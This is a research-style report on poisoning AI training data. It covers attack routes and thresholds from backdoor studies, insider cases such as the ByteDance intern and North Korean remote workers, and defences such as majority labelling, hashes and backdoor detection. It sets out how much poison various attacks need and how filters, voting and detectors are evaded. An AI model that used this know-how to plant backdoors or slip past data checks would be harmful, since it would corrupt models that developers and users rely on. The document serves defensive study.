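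Other results are less favourable to attackers. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Fine-tuning also weakened the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, most of all in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' study, by contrast, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

The two studies may disagree because they implanted different kinds of behaviour. Ordinary training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it rarely corrects what the model has learned to do when the trigger appears. A general preference for Boeing over Airbus can affect many ordinary answers, so clean examples may gradually change it. Model size could also explain the disagreement, since the studies overlap little in the sizes they tested. If the kind of behaviour is the reason, poisoning late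 in training gives a large advantage to someone trying to spread a political bias and a fairly small one to someone planting a backdoor.

### When inspecting the data fails

The amount of poison also matters because a larger batch should be easier to notice. A reviewer who checks 100 random examples from a set of 3,600 would almost certainly come across some of the 600 poisoned ones, but would still have to recognise them as poisoned.

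*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack that an AI judge couldn't filter out even when told how it worked. The attack builds on subliminal learning, the effect in the owl experiment, but works regardless of which model wrote the data and which one trained on it. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. The researchers also used it to plant behaviour that a password activates.

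An inductive backdoor is hard to find because the model infers the trigger or the harmful behaviour from examples that don't contain it, so searching the dataset for it would find nothing. Souly and colleagues cite related work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training text. Hu and colleagues found a similar but less extreme effect. Their file-path trigger worked about as well with paths absent from the training data (92.0%) as with paths in it (92.2%). A defender who blocked every path in the poisoned documents would still have missed others that activate the backdoor.

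Filters can also miss cruder poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues ran their corrupted recordings through four AI models designed to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the recordings that an attacker had supplied directly. The best result came on recordings made on tampered websites, where one model caught 69% and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Removing that 69% would still leave more than 370 poisoned recordings. The web attack began to work at 225 and worked almost every time at 454.

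If inspectors can't recognise poisoned examples, an attacker has less reason to keep the number small. This helps people who produce a lot of the data, such as a vendor, because they could corrupt a large share of their work without it looking unusual. It helps a stranger on the internet much less, since most of what strangers post never reaches the training set.

### What each route could supply

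No published study seems to measure how much of a commercial training set comes from a single annotator or vendor. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Comparisons between the routes therefore combine measured thresholds with assumptions about access.

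| Attacker | What they might supply | Compared with the experiments | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 100 examples out of 4,000, if 40 people share the work equally | Enough for the attack on the shop agent, but not for the one on unfamiliar coding projects | Thresholds measured, workload assumed |
| One vendor | A quarter of a post-training set or more | Enough for all the fine-tuning attacks described here | Thresholds measured, share assumed |
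| One public contributor | 250 short comments that survive filtering, from about 6,300 pages that accept comments | Enough for the gibberish backdoor only if short comments work as well as long documents | Survival simulated, threshold measured separately, combination inferred |
| One intruder | Any records the stolen account can edit | Enough for any of the attacks, if nobody notices the changes | Inferred |

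How much of the data an annotator can corrupt depends heavily on how the developer organises the work. If 100 people share the 4,000 examples, each writes only 40, the number that had no effect on the shop agent. Several recruited annotators could combine their examples, but each additional person might report the plan. An engineer who can edit the finished dataset can change far more of it than an annotator can, and as much as an intruder can.

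A vendor that produces a large share of a dataset could supply enough corrupted examples for even the most demanding of these attacks. One employee who prepares batches for delivery, or a hacker who gets into the vendor's storage, might be able to alter thousands of examples without the company's help.

Graf and colleagues estimate that a public contributor would need 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents into the training data, but that count includes pages with no comment system, which an attacker could skip. On pages that accept comments, about 4% of planted comments survived both conversion to plain text and filtering, so 250 survivors would take about 6,300 pages (250 ÷ 0.04). An automated program could easily post to that many pages, although many sites require an account, and the attacker can't be sure which pages the next crawl will copy.

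This estimate probably makes the task look too easy, because the comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents that made models produce gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of text matters, and not just the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, from more than 200,000 pages. No experiment has tested whether 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long documents.

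More ambitious goals would require more pages. At the same 4% survival rate, placing the 2,500 documents that occasionally made an agent run a command would require about 63,000 pages that accept comments. Placing the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would require more than 12 million. Someone who owns websites could avoid the limit on comment length by publishing whole pages, but those pages would still have to get past the filters.

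Public contributors may also be able to corrupt post-training data by tampering with websites. This data is usually private, but if a developer's agents collect examples from the open web, anyone whose page they visit can influence what they record. In their experiment with tampered websites, Boisvert and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning 2.3% of the web examples, with the developer's automatic checks for bad recordings in place. They didn't measure how many real websites an attacker would need to control to reach 2.3%. A small site would probably contribute very little, but a popular one that the agents visit repeatedly might contribute enough.

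The amount of data is rarely an intruder's main difficulty. Changing 600 records may take no longer than changing six, though it is more likely to be detected if the company compares each version of a dataset with the last. The attack may still fail if the intruder writes poor examples or poisons a dataset the company never uses.

### What would settle the question

Each of these experiments leaves out part of the process. Graf and colleagues simulated the collection and filtering of web pages, but tested the effect of poison on models separately, by mixing chosen amounts directly into the training text. Hu and colleagues included several stages of later training, but they too put their documents directly into the training text, so no filter could remove them. Boisvert and colleagues included data collection and some filtering, but started from models that other developers had already trained.

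A decisive test would use a copy of a real developer's complete process. Researchers would add poison where each kind of attacker could: on simulated web pages, in one annotator's queue, in a vendor's delivery and in the stored files. The data would then go through the developer's usual filters, quality checks and rewriting, followed by every stage of training. Hu and colleagues mention one stage that nobody has tested yet, between pre-training and post-training, when many developers train on especially high-quality text.

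The researchers would have to repeat this with different amounts of poison and with goals of different difficulty, from gibberish to subtle flaws in working code. They would also need to report how often the attack works on a single try and on unfamiliar tasks. If a few hundred planted comments still produced a useful backdoor under these conditions, an attacker usually wouldn't need to recruit an insider or break into a network. If the attack worked only when the poison made up a tenth or more of a private dataset, strangers and individual annotators would mostly be unable to carry it out.

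Few organisations besides the largest AI developers could afford such a test at full scale. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. Publishing the results could help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers would learn how much data they need. Souly and colleagues considered the same risk with their 250-document result and decided that publication helps defenders more, because attackers must choose their poisoned samples first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

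## What is known about contractors, academic partners and employees

The experiments suggest that a large vendor, or an engineer who can edit the finished files, could supply enough corrupted data for most attacks. They can't show whether anyone in such a job would do it, or how soon a colleague would notice. The best evidence on those points comes from cases of misconduct by contractors, university researchers and employees, although few of these involved training data.

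### Contractors

A developer may hire a vendor to produce labels, the vendor may pass the work to a platform or a smaller firm, and the platform may pay people in dozens of countries. If each firm vets only the one directly below it, the developer won't know who wrote a given example.

An identity check at sign-up doesn't establish who does the work afterwards. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza described a Kenyan annotator who began running several accounts in different countries after a platform suspended his account. He worked wherever the pay was best and said that ChatGPT helped him get high marks for quality. His motive was money, but someone with several accounts controls more of a dataset than the client realises.

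Studies of crowd workers have found a lot of careless or dishonest work. In one study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 25% to 35% of responses looked unreliable. According to Hershkovitz, the study also found that insincere responses rose by more than 200% between 2018 and 2020. The workers were answering research surveys, so the rate for labelling could be quite different. In 2023 researchers at the Swiss university EPFL gave Mechanical Turk workers a text to summarise and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a chatbot. Chatbots have improved so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

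In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported that Scale AI, then a leading supplier of training data, had also struggled to keep out unqualified contributors, who submitted spam while the company was working on Google's Gemini models. The 2026 breach at Mercor exposed a different weakness, since hackers carried it out rather than the vendor's own workers.

People cheat in this way to get paid for less effort. Their errors are mostly haphazard, so they may lower a model's quality but are unlikely to give it a backdoor. But an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers adds the chatbot's maker to the supply chain without the client knowing.

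### Could 3% to 5% of annotators alter a model?

Hershkovitz infers from the survey figures that even 3% to 5% of annotators, if they coordinated, "could significantly and systematically alter model behavior". The footnote cites *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), which shows that false labels alone can plant a backdoor. But the paper's main text doesn't contain the 3% to 5% figure, and its experiments involved no human annotators.

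Jha and colleagues mostly used CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training pictures of things like trucks and deer. They wanted a model to misclassify trucks whenever a picture contained a certain visual pattern. They first gave a model this backdoor in the ordinary way, by training it on pictures that contained the pattern. A program then worked out which false labels, attached to clean pictures, would push a new model through nearly the same changes during training. The new model learned the backdoor even though none of its training pictures contained the pattern.

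With 1,000 false labels, 2% of the total, the attack worked in 99.4% of tests, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 300 false labels, it worked in 54.9%. The results depended heavily on the trigger pattern and the model. With a trigger that changed just three pixels, 1,500 false labels worked in only 29.9% of tests, and 1,000 false labels worked in 48.0% on another type of model.

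The 2% in this experiment is a share of labels, not people, and the attacker could choose the most useful pictures from the entire dataset. Annotators can label only the pictures assigned to them. Suppose 5% of the annotators work together, and each annotator labels an equal, random share of the 50,000 pictures. The group would label 2,500 pictures, but only about 50 of them would be among the 1,000 the program would have picked. The group could instead choose the best of its own 2,500, but Jha and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the attacker knew less of the dataset. Choosing pictures at random worked much worse, and simpler ways of choosing them needed about ten times as many false labels.

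The group's task would be harder if several people labeled each picture. If three people label each one and the majority decides, the group controls a picture only when at least two of its members receive it. If the group makes up 5% of the workforce, that happens for about 0.7% of pictures (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), or roughly 360 of the 50,000, and the group can't choose which ones.

The cited paper does not support the inference, though the inference could still hold in some circumstances. A few fast workers sometimes do most of the tasks on a platform, in which case 5% of the people might produce far more than 5% of the labels. Annotators who write whole examples also have more influence than those who choose labels. In the tests by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned recordings, only 2.4% of the training set, were enough to corrupt the shop agent. The group would still have to keep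 its plan secret, and at a vendor with 1,000 annotators, 5% is 50 people, unless one person is running many of the accounts.

### North Korean remote workers

One state, North Korea, is known to place large numbers of people in contract jobs. Thousands of its IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. An accomplice in the United States often receives the employer's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker seems to be logging in from there.

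In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states and said North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. The following month, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies.

At least two of these workers got close to AI development. KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to recognise scams, hired one in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The man passed four video interviews, and the background check found nothing wrong because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert when his new laptop started loading malware, and the company's staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes later.

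In the other case, the Justice Department alleged theft. It said that from January to April 2024, someone working with the North Korean scheme remotely accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained export-controlled military data.

Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that such applicants were increasingly seeking jobs in AI and machine learning. There seems to be no public case of a North Korean worker labelling or altering training data, but annotation platforms would be an obvious place to look for one because they hire remotely, in bulk and with less vetting than KnowBe4 applied.

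North Korea gets workers hired in weeks by applying for large numbers of jobs and taking whichever it gets. This weakens one argument against using people, that getting an agent into position takes years. The approach wouldn't help a state that needs someone in one particular laboratory, and it wouldn't work at all against a military project that requires staff to come to a secure building. North Korea has a reason not to sabotage its employers' data, because a worker who gets caught stops earning.

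### Academic partners and the Linux patches

Universities run joint laboratories with companies, send them student interns and publish datasets that companies download. Whoever maintains a shared dataset can change any record in its next version. A visiting student may have the same access to a company's files as its employees, though the main check on the student may be a supervisor's recommendation. There seems to be no public case of an academic partner secretly corrupting a dataset that a company then used to train a model.

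The closest thing to a test involved ordinary software. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each patch fixed a small bug but would also have introduced a security weakness. Wu and Lu did this without asking permission, to see whether the project's reviewers would notice.

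The Linux developers learned of the study when the researchers publicised their paper a few months later. In April 2021 another member of the group submitted faulty patches. A senior Linux developer took them for a continuation of the experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

The paper had presented the study as evidence that such patches could get through. But the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board examined the patches sent under false names and concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid one.

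Wu and Lu sent their patches under invented names from ordinary email accounts, so they were testing how Linux treats strangers. This makes the patches an example of public-source poisoning rather than human-enabled delivery, though people often describe the episode as an abuse of the trust given to researchers. Trust in the university mattered afterwards, when volunteers reviewed 435 earlier contributions from its staff and students. They found 39 (about 9%) that still needed correcting, and nothing to suggest that anyone had made those mistakes on purpose.

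A dataset maintainer could hide deliberate errors more easily than the Minnesota researchers could. Reviewers read a proposed change to Linux line by line and can work out what it does. Few people would check 10,000 new labelled pictures from a partner university, and a reviewer who found 9% of the labels wrong would probably assume that tired students had made mistakes.

### Research-security rules and suspicion by nationality

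Governments have responded to the risk from academic partners mainly by monitoring foreign ties. NSPM-33, a US presidential memorandum from January 2021, requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research-security programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Researchers who apply for federal grants must also disclose foreign positions and funding. The rules are designed to prevent theft and hidden conflicts of interest, so inspectors might learn from a disclosure form that a dataset's maintainer has a second employer abroad, but not that the labels are wrong.

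The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. This should make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet and recruit someone who works in a Chinese laboratory, the sort of agent Conti recommends.

Rules about rival countries can easily lead to suspicion of everyone who comes from them. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. In one of the best-known cases, prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and dropped all the charges a year later. The department ended the campaign after critics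 said it treated people with ties to China unfairly. A survey published in 2023 found that 61% of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent had thought about leaving the country.

Supporters of closer checks argue that the risk differs between countries. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives who still live in China. This argument has some force, but it is a better reason to limit what any one person can change in a dataset than to judge people by their nationality.

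Suppose 10,000 visiting researchers include five foreign agents, all from a group of 3,000 with the same nationality. Investigating the whole group would place 2,995 innocent people under suspicion to find the five agents, and the sponsor could recruit someone of another nationality next time. The man now said to have carried Stuxnet into Natanz was Dutch, so a guard looking for Americans or Israelis would have let him through.

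Conti cites the large share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stay in the United States as a sign of how exposed AI research is to infiltration. The same figures show how much of that research depends on these graduates, and American laboratories would lose a lot if they left.

### The ByteDance intern

Employees usually have the widest access. The most detailed public case of an employee damaging AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The man accused was both an intern there and a graduate student at Peking University, which shows that the categories of employee and academic partner can overlap.

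In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that a ByteDance intern had caused losses of up to $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed him in August for interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models were unaffected.

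The following month ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, an internal notice said he had altered code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. A company insider said Tian had repeatedly denied it, blamed another intern and complained to the police about defamation (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

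Tian now admits part of it. In a podcast released in October 2026, he said that a new intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and that managers had done nothing. He said he had a chatbot write a program to stall or stop that intern's work, and used it about five times in about ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press commonly uses for the case. A court treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime, and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and give up his internship wages (杨, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, 2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026).

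Several of Tian's former colleagues, writing under their own names, answered the podcast with a long report accusing him of much more. They say that the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the date in ByteDance's notice, and went on until 30 July. These are one side's claims, and Tian had not publicly answered them by mid-October.

According to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the first project affected was an image generator run by another student intern, from the University of Hong Kong. It used a separate language model to turn captions into numbers, and stored the numbers on a shared server. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports that training kept failing until the student downloaded a fresh copy of the language model, and that the team later found someone had altered the shared copy. The colleagues say Tian had added random noise to the shared copy.

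Most of the other alleged tampering was with code. One change made a model adjust itself towards larger errors instead of smaller ones, according to 君泽's essay *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). Another changed the order of the training data on every run, so that engineers couldn't reproduce a fault and trace its cause.

ByteDance accused Tian only of altering code, but noise in the language model would have corrupted the numbers the image generator learned from, even though the pictures and captions were unchanged. If this allegation is true, part of the case is very close to data poisoning. It would count as sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's terms, because it made a model worse without adding hidden behaviour.

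Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause of the failures. The colleagues say the scripts replaced system files, then restored the original dates and permissions, and also imitated occasional hardware faults. The search ended on 30 July, when the team reportedly caught Tian in the act. The main evidence in the colleagues' report is a set of scripts from his personal directory.

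According to his colleagues, discovery took about four and a half months, even though training runs were visibly failing and engineers in three cities were looking for the cause. A backdoor would not have made the runs fail, so nobody would have started looking. Tian also seems to have been a careless saboteur if he really left the scripts in a folder under his own name, which someone with professional support probably would not do.

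His motive is also in dispute. Tian says he was protecting colleagues from an intern who took too much computing power. 虎嗅网 objects that the first project used fewer than 100 processors and that nobody was monopolising them at the time. Both versions describe a quarrel inside one team, with no foreign government or rival company involved.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Nobody has accused him of altering training data, and he is presumed innocent. The case is relevant because it shows how an AI company investigated one of its own employees and how hard it can be to tell whether a state was involved.

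On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that somebody had put it there two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use the room.

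Other evidence came from his movements and computer use. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in another room, and security staff found his wallet, ID and a similar recorder in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). He had also repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI says he used his wife's AI chatbot to plan the recording and that the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, as Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.

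OpenAI said that its own AI models had helped identify the employee accused of planting a bug. It also said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

If the dates are right, discovery took two days, compared with weeks or months at ByteDance. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, since anyone in a room full of people could find a recorder by reaching behind the television, while an altered label looks like all the others. The cameras and the bag search would not have helped against an engineer who changed records from their own desk.

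Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel called such cases a counterintelligence priority, and that prosecutors told the court Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The judge at first kept him in jail as a flight risk. In November the defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't finished.

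The judge released the former OpenAI engineer on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors soon asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing would take place on 3 December. Contact with a foreign official can be evidence of recruitment, but it can also come from a family friendship or a business connection.

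### Signs of a state behind an insider

| Case | From act to discovery | What exposed it | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches, 2020 | A few months | The researchers publicised their study | None |
| KnowBe4's recruit, 2024 | Less than a day | Security software on the laptop | North Korea |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | About ten days, up to two months or four and a half months, depending on the account | Failed training runs, then scripts in the intern's directory | None alleged |
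| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | About two days | Staff found the device | Suspected, not charged |

The North Korean scheme is the only case here with an established link to a state, and its main aim was money. Investigators could establish the link because the scheme is so large. The same accomplices, stolen identities and payment channels turned up at many companies, so one discovery led to others. A state that placed data poisoners at hundreds of vendors would risk exposure in the same way. A single agent in a single laboratory would leave no such pattern, and investigators could rely only on that person's messages, finances and any confession.

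The Linux researchers revealed their own work, but the other three cases were discovered through obvious signs, such as malware or a crashed training run. An insider who only mislabelled data would avoid most of these signs, so careful poisoning could probably last longer than the known cases suggest. These cases can't show how many careful poisoners there are, if any.

Tian and the labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues who sabotaged their work acted on workplace grievances. An intelligence service might look for people like them, since a resentful employee already has access and a motive. But the grievance would also give investigators a complete explanation for the damage, so they might never look for a sponsor. In its notice, ByteDance attributed Tian's sabotage to unhappiness over resources. That is probably correct, but the company would likely have reached the same conclusion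 if somebody had paid him.

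## Whether defenders can detect and block each route

Most insiders in the known cases gave themselves away through malware, crashed programs or a hidden device. Someone who only mislabels data would leave none of these signs, so defenders need checks on the data itself and on everyone who can change it. Many such checks exist, but most work against only one or two of the routes. Background checks on employees, for example, don't stop an intruder with a stolen password. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, and advises the people responsible for government AI systems to assume that some poisoning will get through.

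### Employees and contractors

Screening can keep out applicants with false identities or undisclosed ties, but it is weakest against professionals. The North Korean worker whom KnowBe4 hired had passed four interviews and a background check. Screening also can't predict whether someone will recruit an honest employee later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies tell regulators how they vet staff and how many people hold each level of access. It warns that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially difficult to catch.

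Least access means giving each person only the permissions their job requires. It limits how much data one person can corrupt, which matters because some attacks work only above a sharp threshold of poisoned data. In the experiment with the simulated shop, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect and 100 almost always worked. A rule that no annotator may supply more than 1% of a dataset would have kept a lone attacker near the harmless end of that range. But the threshold varies by attack, and a developer can't know it in advance.

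Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve any change to a dataset or to the filters that clean it. This is a good defence against an engineer who wants to delete correctly labelled photographs of vans, because a colleague would have to agree. It does much less against a contractor who delivers 10,000 labelled photographs, because the approver will check only a few before approving them. Senior managers can also often override such controls.

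Change logs help with investigation more than prevention. Colleagues of the ByteDance intern say his scripts restored the original dates on the files he had altered. A log on storage that nobody can overwrite would have kept the true times, although somebody would still have had to read it. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of these measures slow people down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them. Splitting the work on filters between teams has another drawback, because it gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole system.

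### Three labels for every item

A client can limit the damage from dishonest annotators by having three people label each item and accepting the majority answer. If 5% of the annotators collude and the client assigns three at random to each item, they form a majority on about 0.7% of items.

In the city example, the group would control about 1,450 of the 200,000 photographs, but it couldn't choose which ones. If 1,000 photographs show vans with yellow roof racks, it would control only about seven of them. Two honest annotators would outvote a single colluder on about 135 others (3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 13.5%). A client who checked where annotators disagreed might notice that the disputed vans all had yellow racks.

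Both protections depend on random assignment. Some platforms let workers choose their own tasks, so two colluders can pick the same photograph. The 200,000 photographs need 600,000 labels, and the group supplies 30,000 of them. By putting two labels on each photograph, it could control 15,000 photographs, including all 1,000 of the vans it is targeting. The honest third annotator on each van would always be outvoted and might look like the unreliable one.

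The check can also fail if one vendor supplies all three labels for a photograph. Even if three different people assign the labels, a manager could instruct all of them, or someone could edit the batch before delivery. If the client divides the photographs equally among 20 vendors and one is corrupt, that vendor controls every label on 5% of the photographs.

| How the client gets its labels | Share of items the group controls | Photographs out of 200,000 |
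|---|---|---|
| Three random annotators, 5% of whom collude | 0.7% | 1,450 |
| Five random annotators, 5% of whom collude | 0.1% | 230 |
| Three annotators who choose their items, 5% of whom collude | Up to 7.5% | 15,000 |
| All three labels from one vendor, with one of 20 equal vendors corrupt | 5% | 10,000 |
| Three random annotators, with colluders supplying half of all labels | 50% | 100,000 |

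The last row is more plausible than it looks, because a small group of annotators may do most of the labelling. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied people paid to spread spam and follow accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo, and found that 8.9% of them had done 90% of the tasks. If labelling were as uneven, the busiest 5% of annotators would supply at least half of the labels.

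Researchers have long known that majority voting is vulnerable to collusion, which *Social Turing Tests* described in 2012. Another common safeguard is to mix in test questions with known answers, but *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that someone running many false accounts may recognise the test questions and answer them honestly. A colluder who mislabels only vans with yellow racks would need to recognise the test questions only if one of them showed such a van.

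Clients can also look for suspicious workers instead of suspicious labels. Wang and colleagues compared about 29,000 paid Weibo accounts with ordinary ones on 35 measures, such as how many comments their posts received and whether they posted in bursts. Their best detector was 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate for the busiest workers.

The detectors did much worse once workers adapted. If each worker knew exactly which measures to change, altering five let 99% escape all four main detectors. With more realistic knowledge, workers had to alter about 15, and up to 98% then escaped the detector that was easiest to fool. Wang and colleagues also found that planting false examples in a detector's training data made the detector much less effective. These workers were spammers, and spamming changes most of what an account does, so an annotator who deliberately mislabels only a few hundred vans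 would be harder to pick out.

### Public sources and the limits of a hash

A developer who downloads public data once and keeps a fixed copy is safe from anyone who changes the source afterwards. Hashes extend this protection to people who download the data later, although using them means discarding some good data. Together, fixed copies and hashes are a strong defence against someone who buys a lapsed domain.

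A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. Suppose a stranger posts a picture of a van with the caption "minibus", and the city's supplier copies the post and then calculates a hash. The hash will match at every later check even though the label is wrong.

A digital signature is evidence of whose key approved a file, but it doesn't show that the signer was honest or that nobody had stolen the key. The hackers who uploaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM used the project's own credentials, so checking which account had published them would have revealed nothing wrong. Comparing the release with the public source code would have been more useful, because the source code had not changed. Provenance records make such comparisons possible if they cover every step, not just the last. Banerjee and Aarne say that data vendors still lack a convincing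 way to show buyers that nobody has tampered with a dataset, and call for more research.

Developers can also restrict which sites they collect from. A list of approved sources keeps out unknown sites, but it doesn't stop strangers from commenting on approved ones. Blocklists are easier to apply, but a list of known Russian propaganda sites missed most of the documents supporting the propaganda. Stricter lists also leave developers with less text to train on.

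Filters have a similar trade-off, because those that catch more poison usually discard more good text. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, an outsider has to plant 287 million tokens if the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, but only about 29 million if it catches 99%.

The example assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 100 trillion training tokens, the developer would lose a trillion, or about 3,500 clean tokens for each of the 287 million poisoned ones. Filters may fail completely against attacks such as Phantom Transfer, whose samples look like ordinary data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to check that a filter is still working. This test would reveal a sabotaged filter, but not an attack the filter's designers had never seen.

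### Intruders and RAND's security levels

Hashes and signed records are more useful against intruders, because an intruder usually changes data after the developer has received it. If the developer recalculates the hashes regularly and keeps the original hashes where the intruder can't reach them, an edited photograph won't match its original hash. An intruder who changes a processing script is harder to catch, since the original photographs stay the same. The developer can check for this by rerunning the approved script on a separate machine and comparing the results. But an intruder can get past these checks by reaching the data before anyone has calculated a hash, or by stealing the accounts of both people who must approve a change.

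Checking is harder during training because the model's weights change constantly and there is no approved version to compare them with. Saving every intermediate version would take an enormous amount of storage, and two training runs on the same data normally give different weights. Banerjee and Aarne hope that researchers can make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it and look for differences.

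How much of this a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, defines security levels for AI developers by the strongest attacker each level should be able to resist. Banerjee and Aarne describe the top three levels as follows.

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
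| 4 | Routine operations by foreign intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | About 100 for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 over several years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 4 attackers include hackers and specialists in recruiting people and in physical operations. A developer facing such a team can't treat insiders and intrusion as separate problems, because the team will use whichever is easier. The reported Stuxnet operation, with two front companies and about three years of preparation, looks more like level 5.

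RAND designed the levels to protect a model's weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards institute, NIST, to extend them to tampering, which calls for somewhat different defences. Limits on outgoing data help against theft because a thief has to get a very large file out of the building or the network, but a poisoner may only need to change a few hundred records, without taking anything out. Banerjee and Aarne also say that defences at levels 4 and 5 need more research before companies can use them.

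At least one leading developer, Anthropic, admits that it can't yet stop the most capable insiders. It wrote in its February 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of its current security standard, and that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues, who quote this passage, take such insiders to include people working with a state's intelligence service. The passage is about security in general and doesn't specifically address poisoning, but someone who can get past the protections on a company's most valuable files can probably also change its training data.

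### Inspecting the finished model

A developer can also test the trained model for backdoors. This is the only defence that works the same way whichever route the attacker used, and a buyer who never saw the training data can use it too. The largest public effort to develop such tests was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2020.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the tester has other clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

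False alarms were a persistent problem. A model may learn on its own that cows always stand on grass, and then misjudge any picture with grass in it. An attacker could exploit this shortcut like a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Flagging such a model identifies a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone attacked it.

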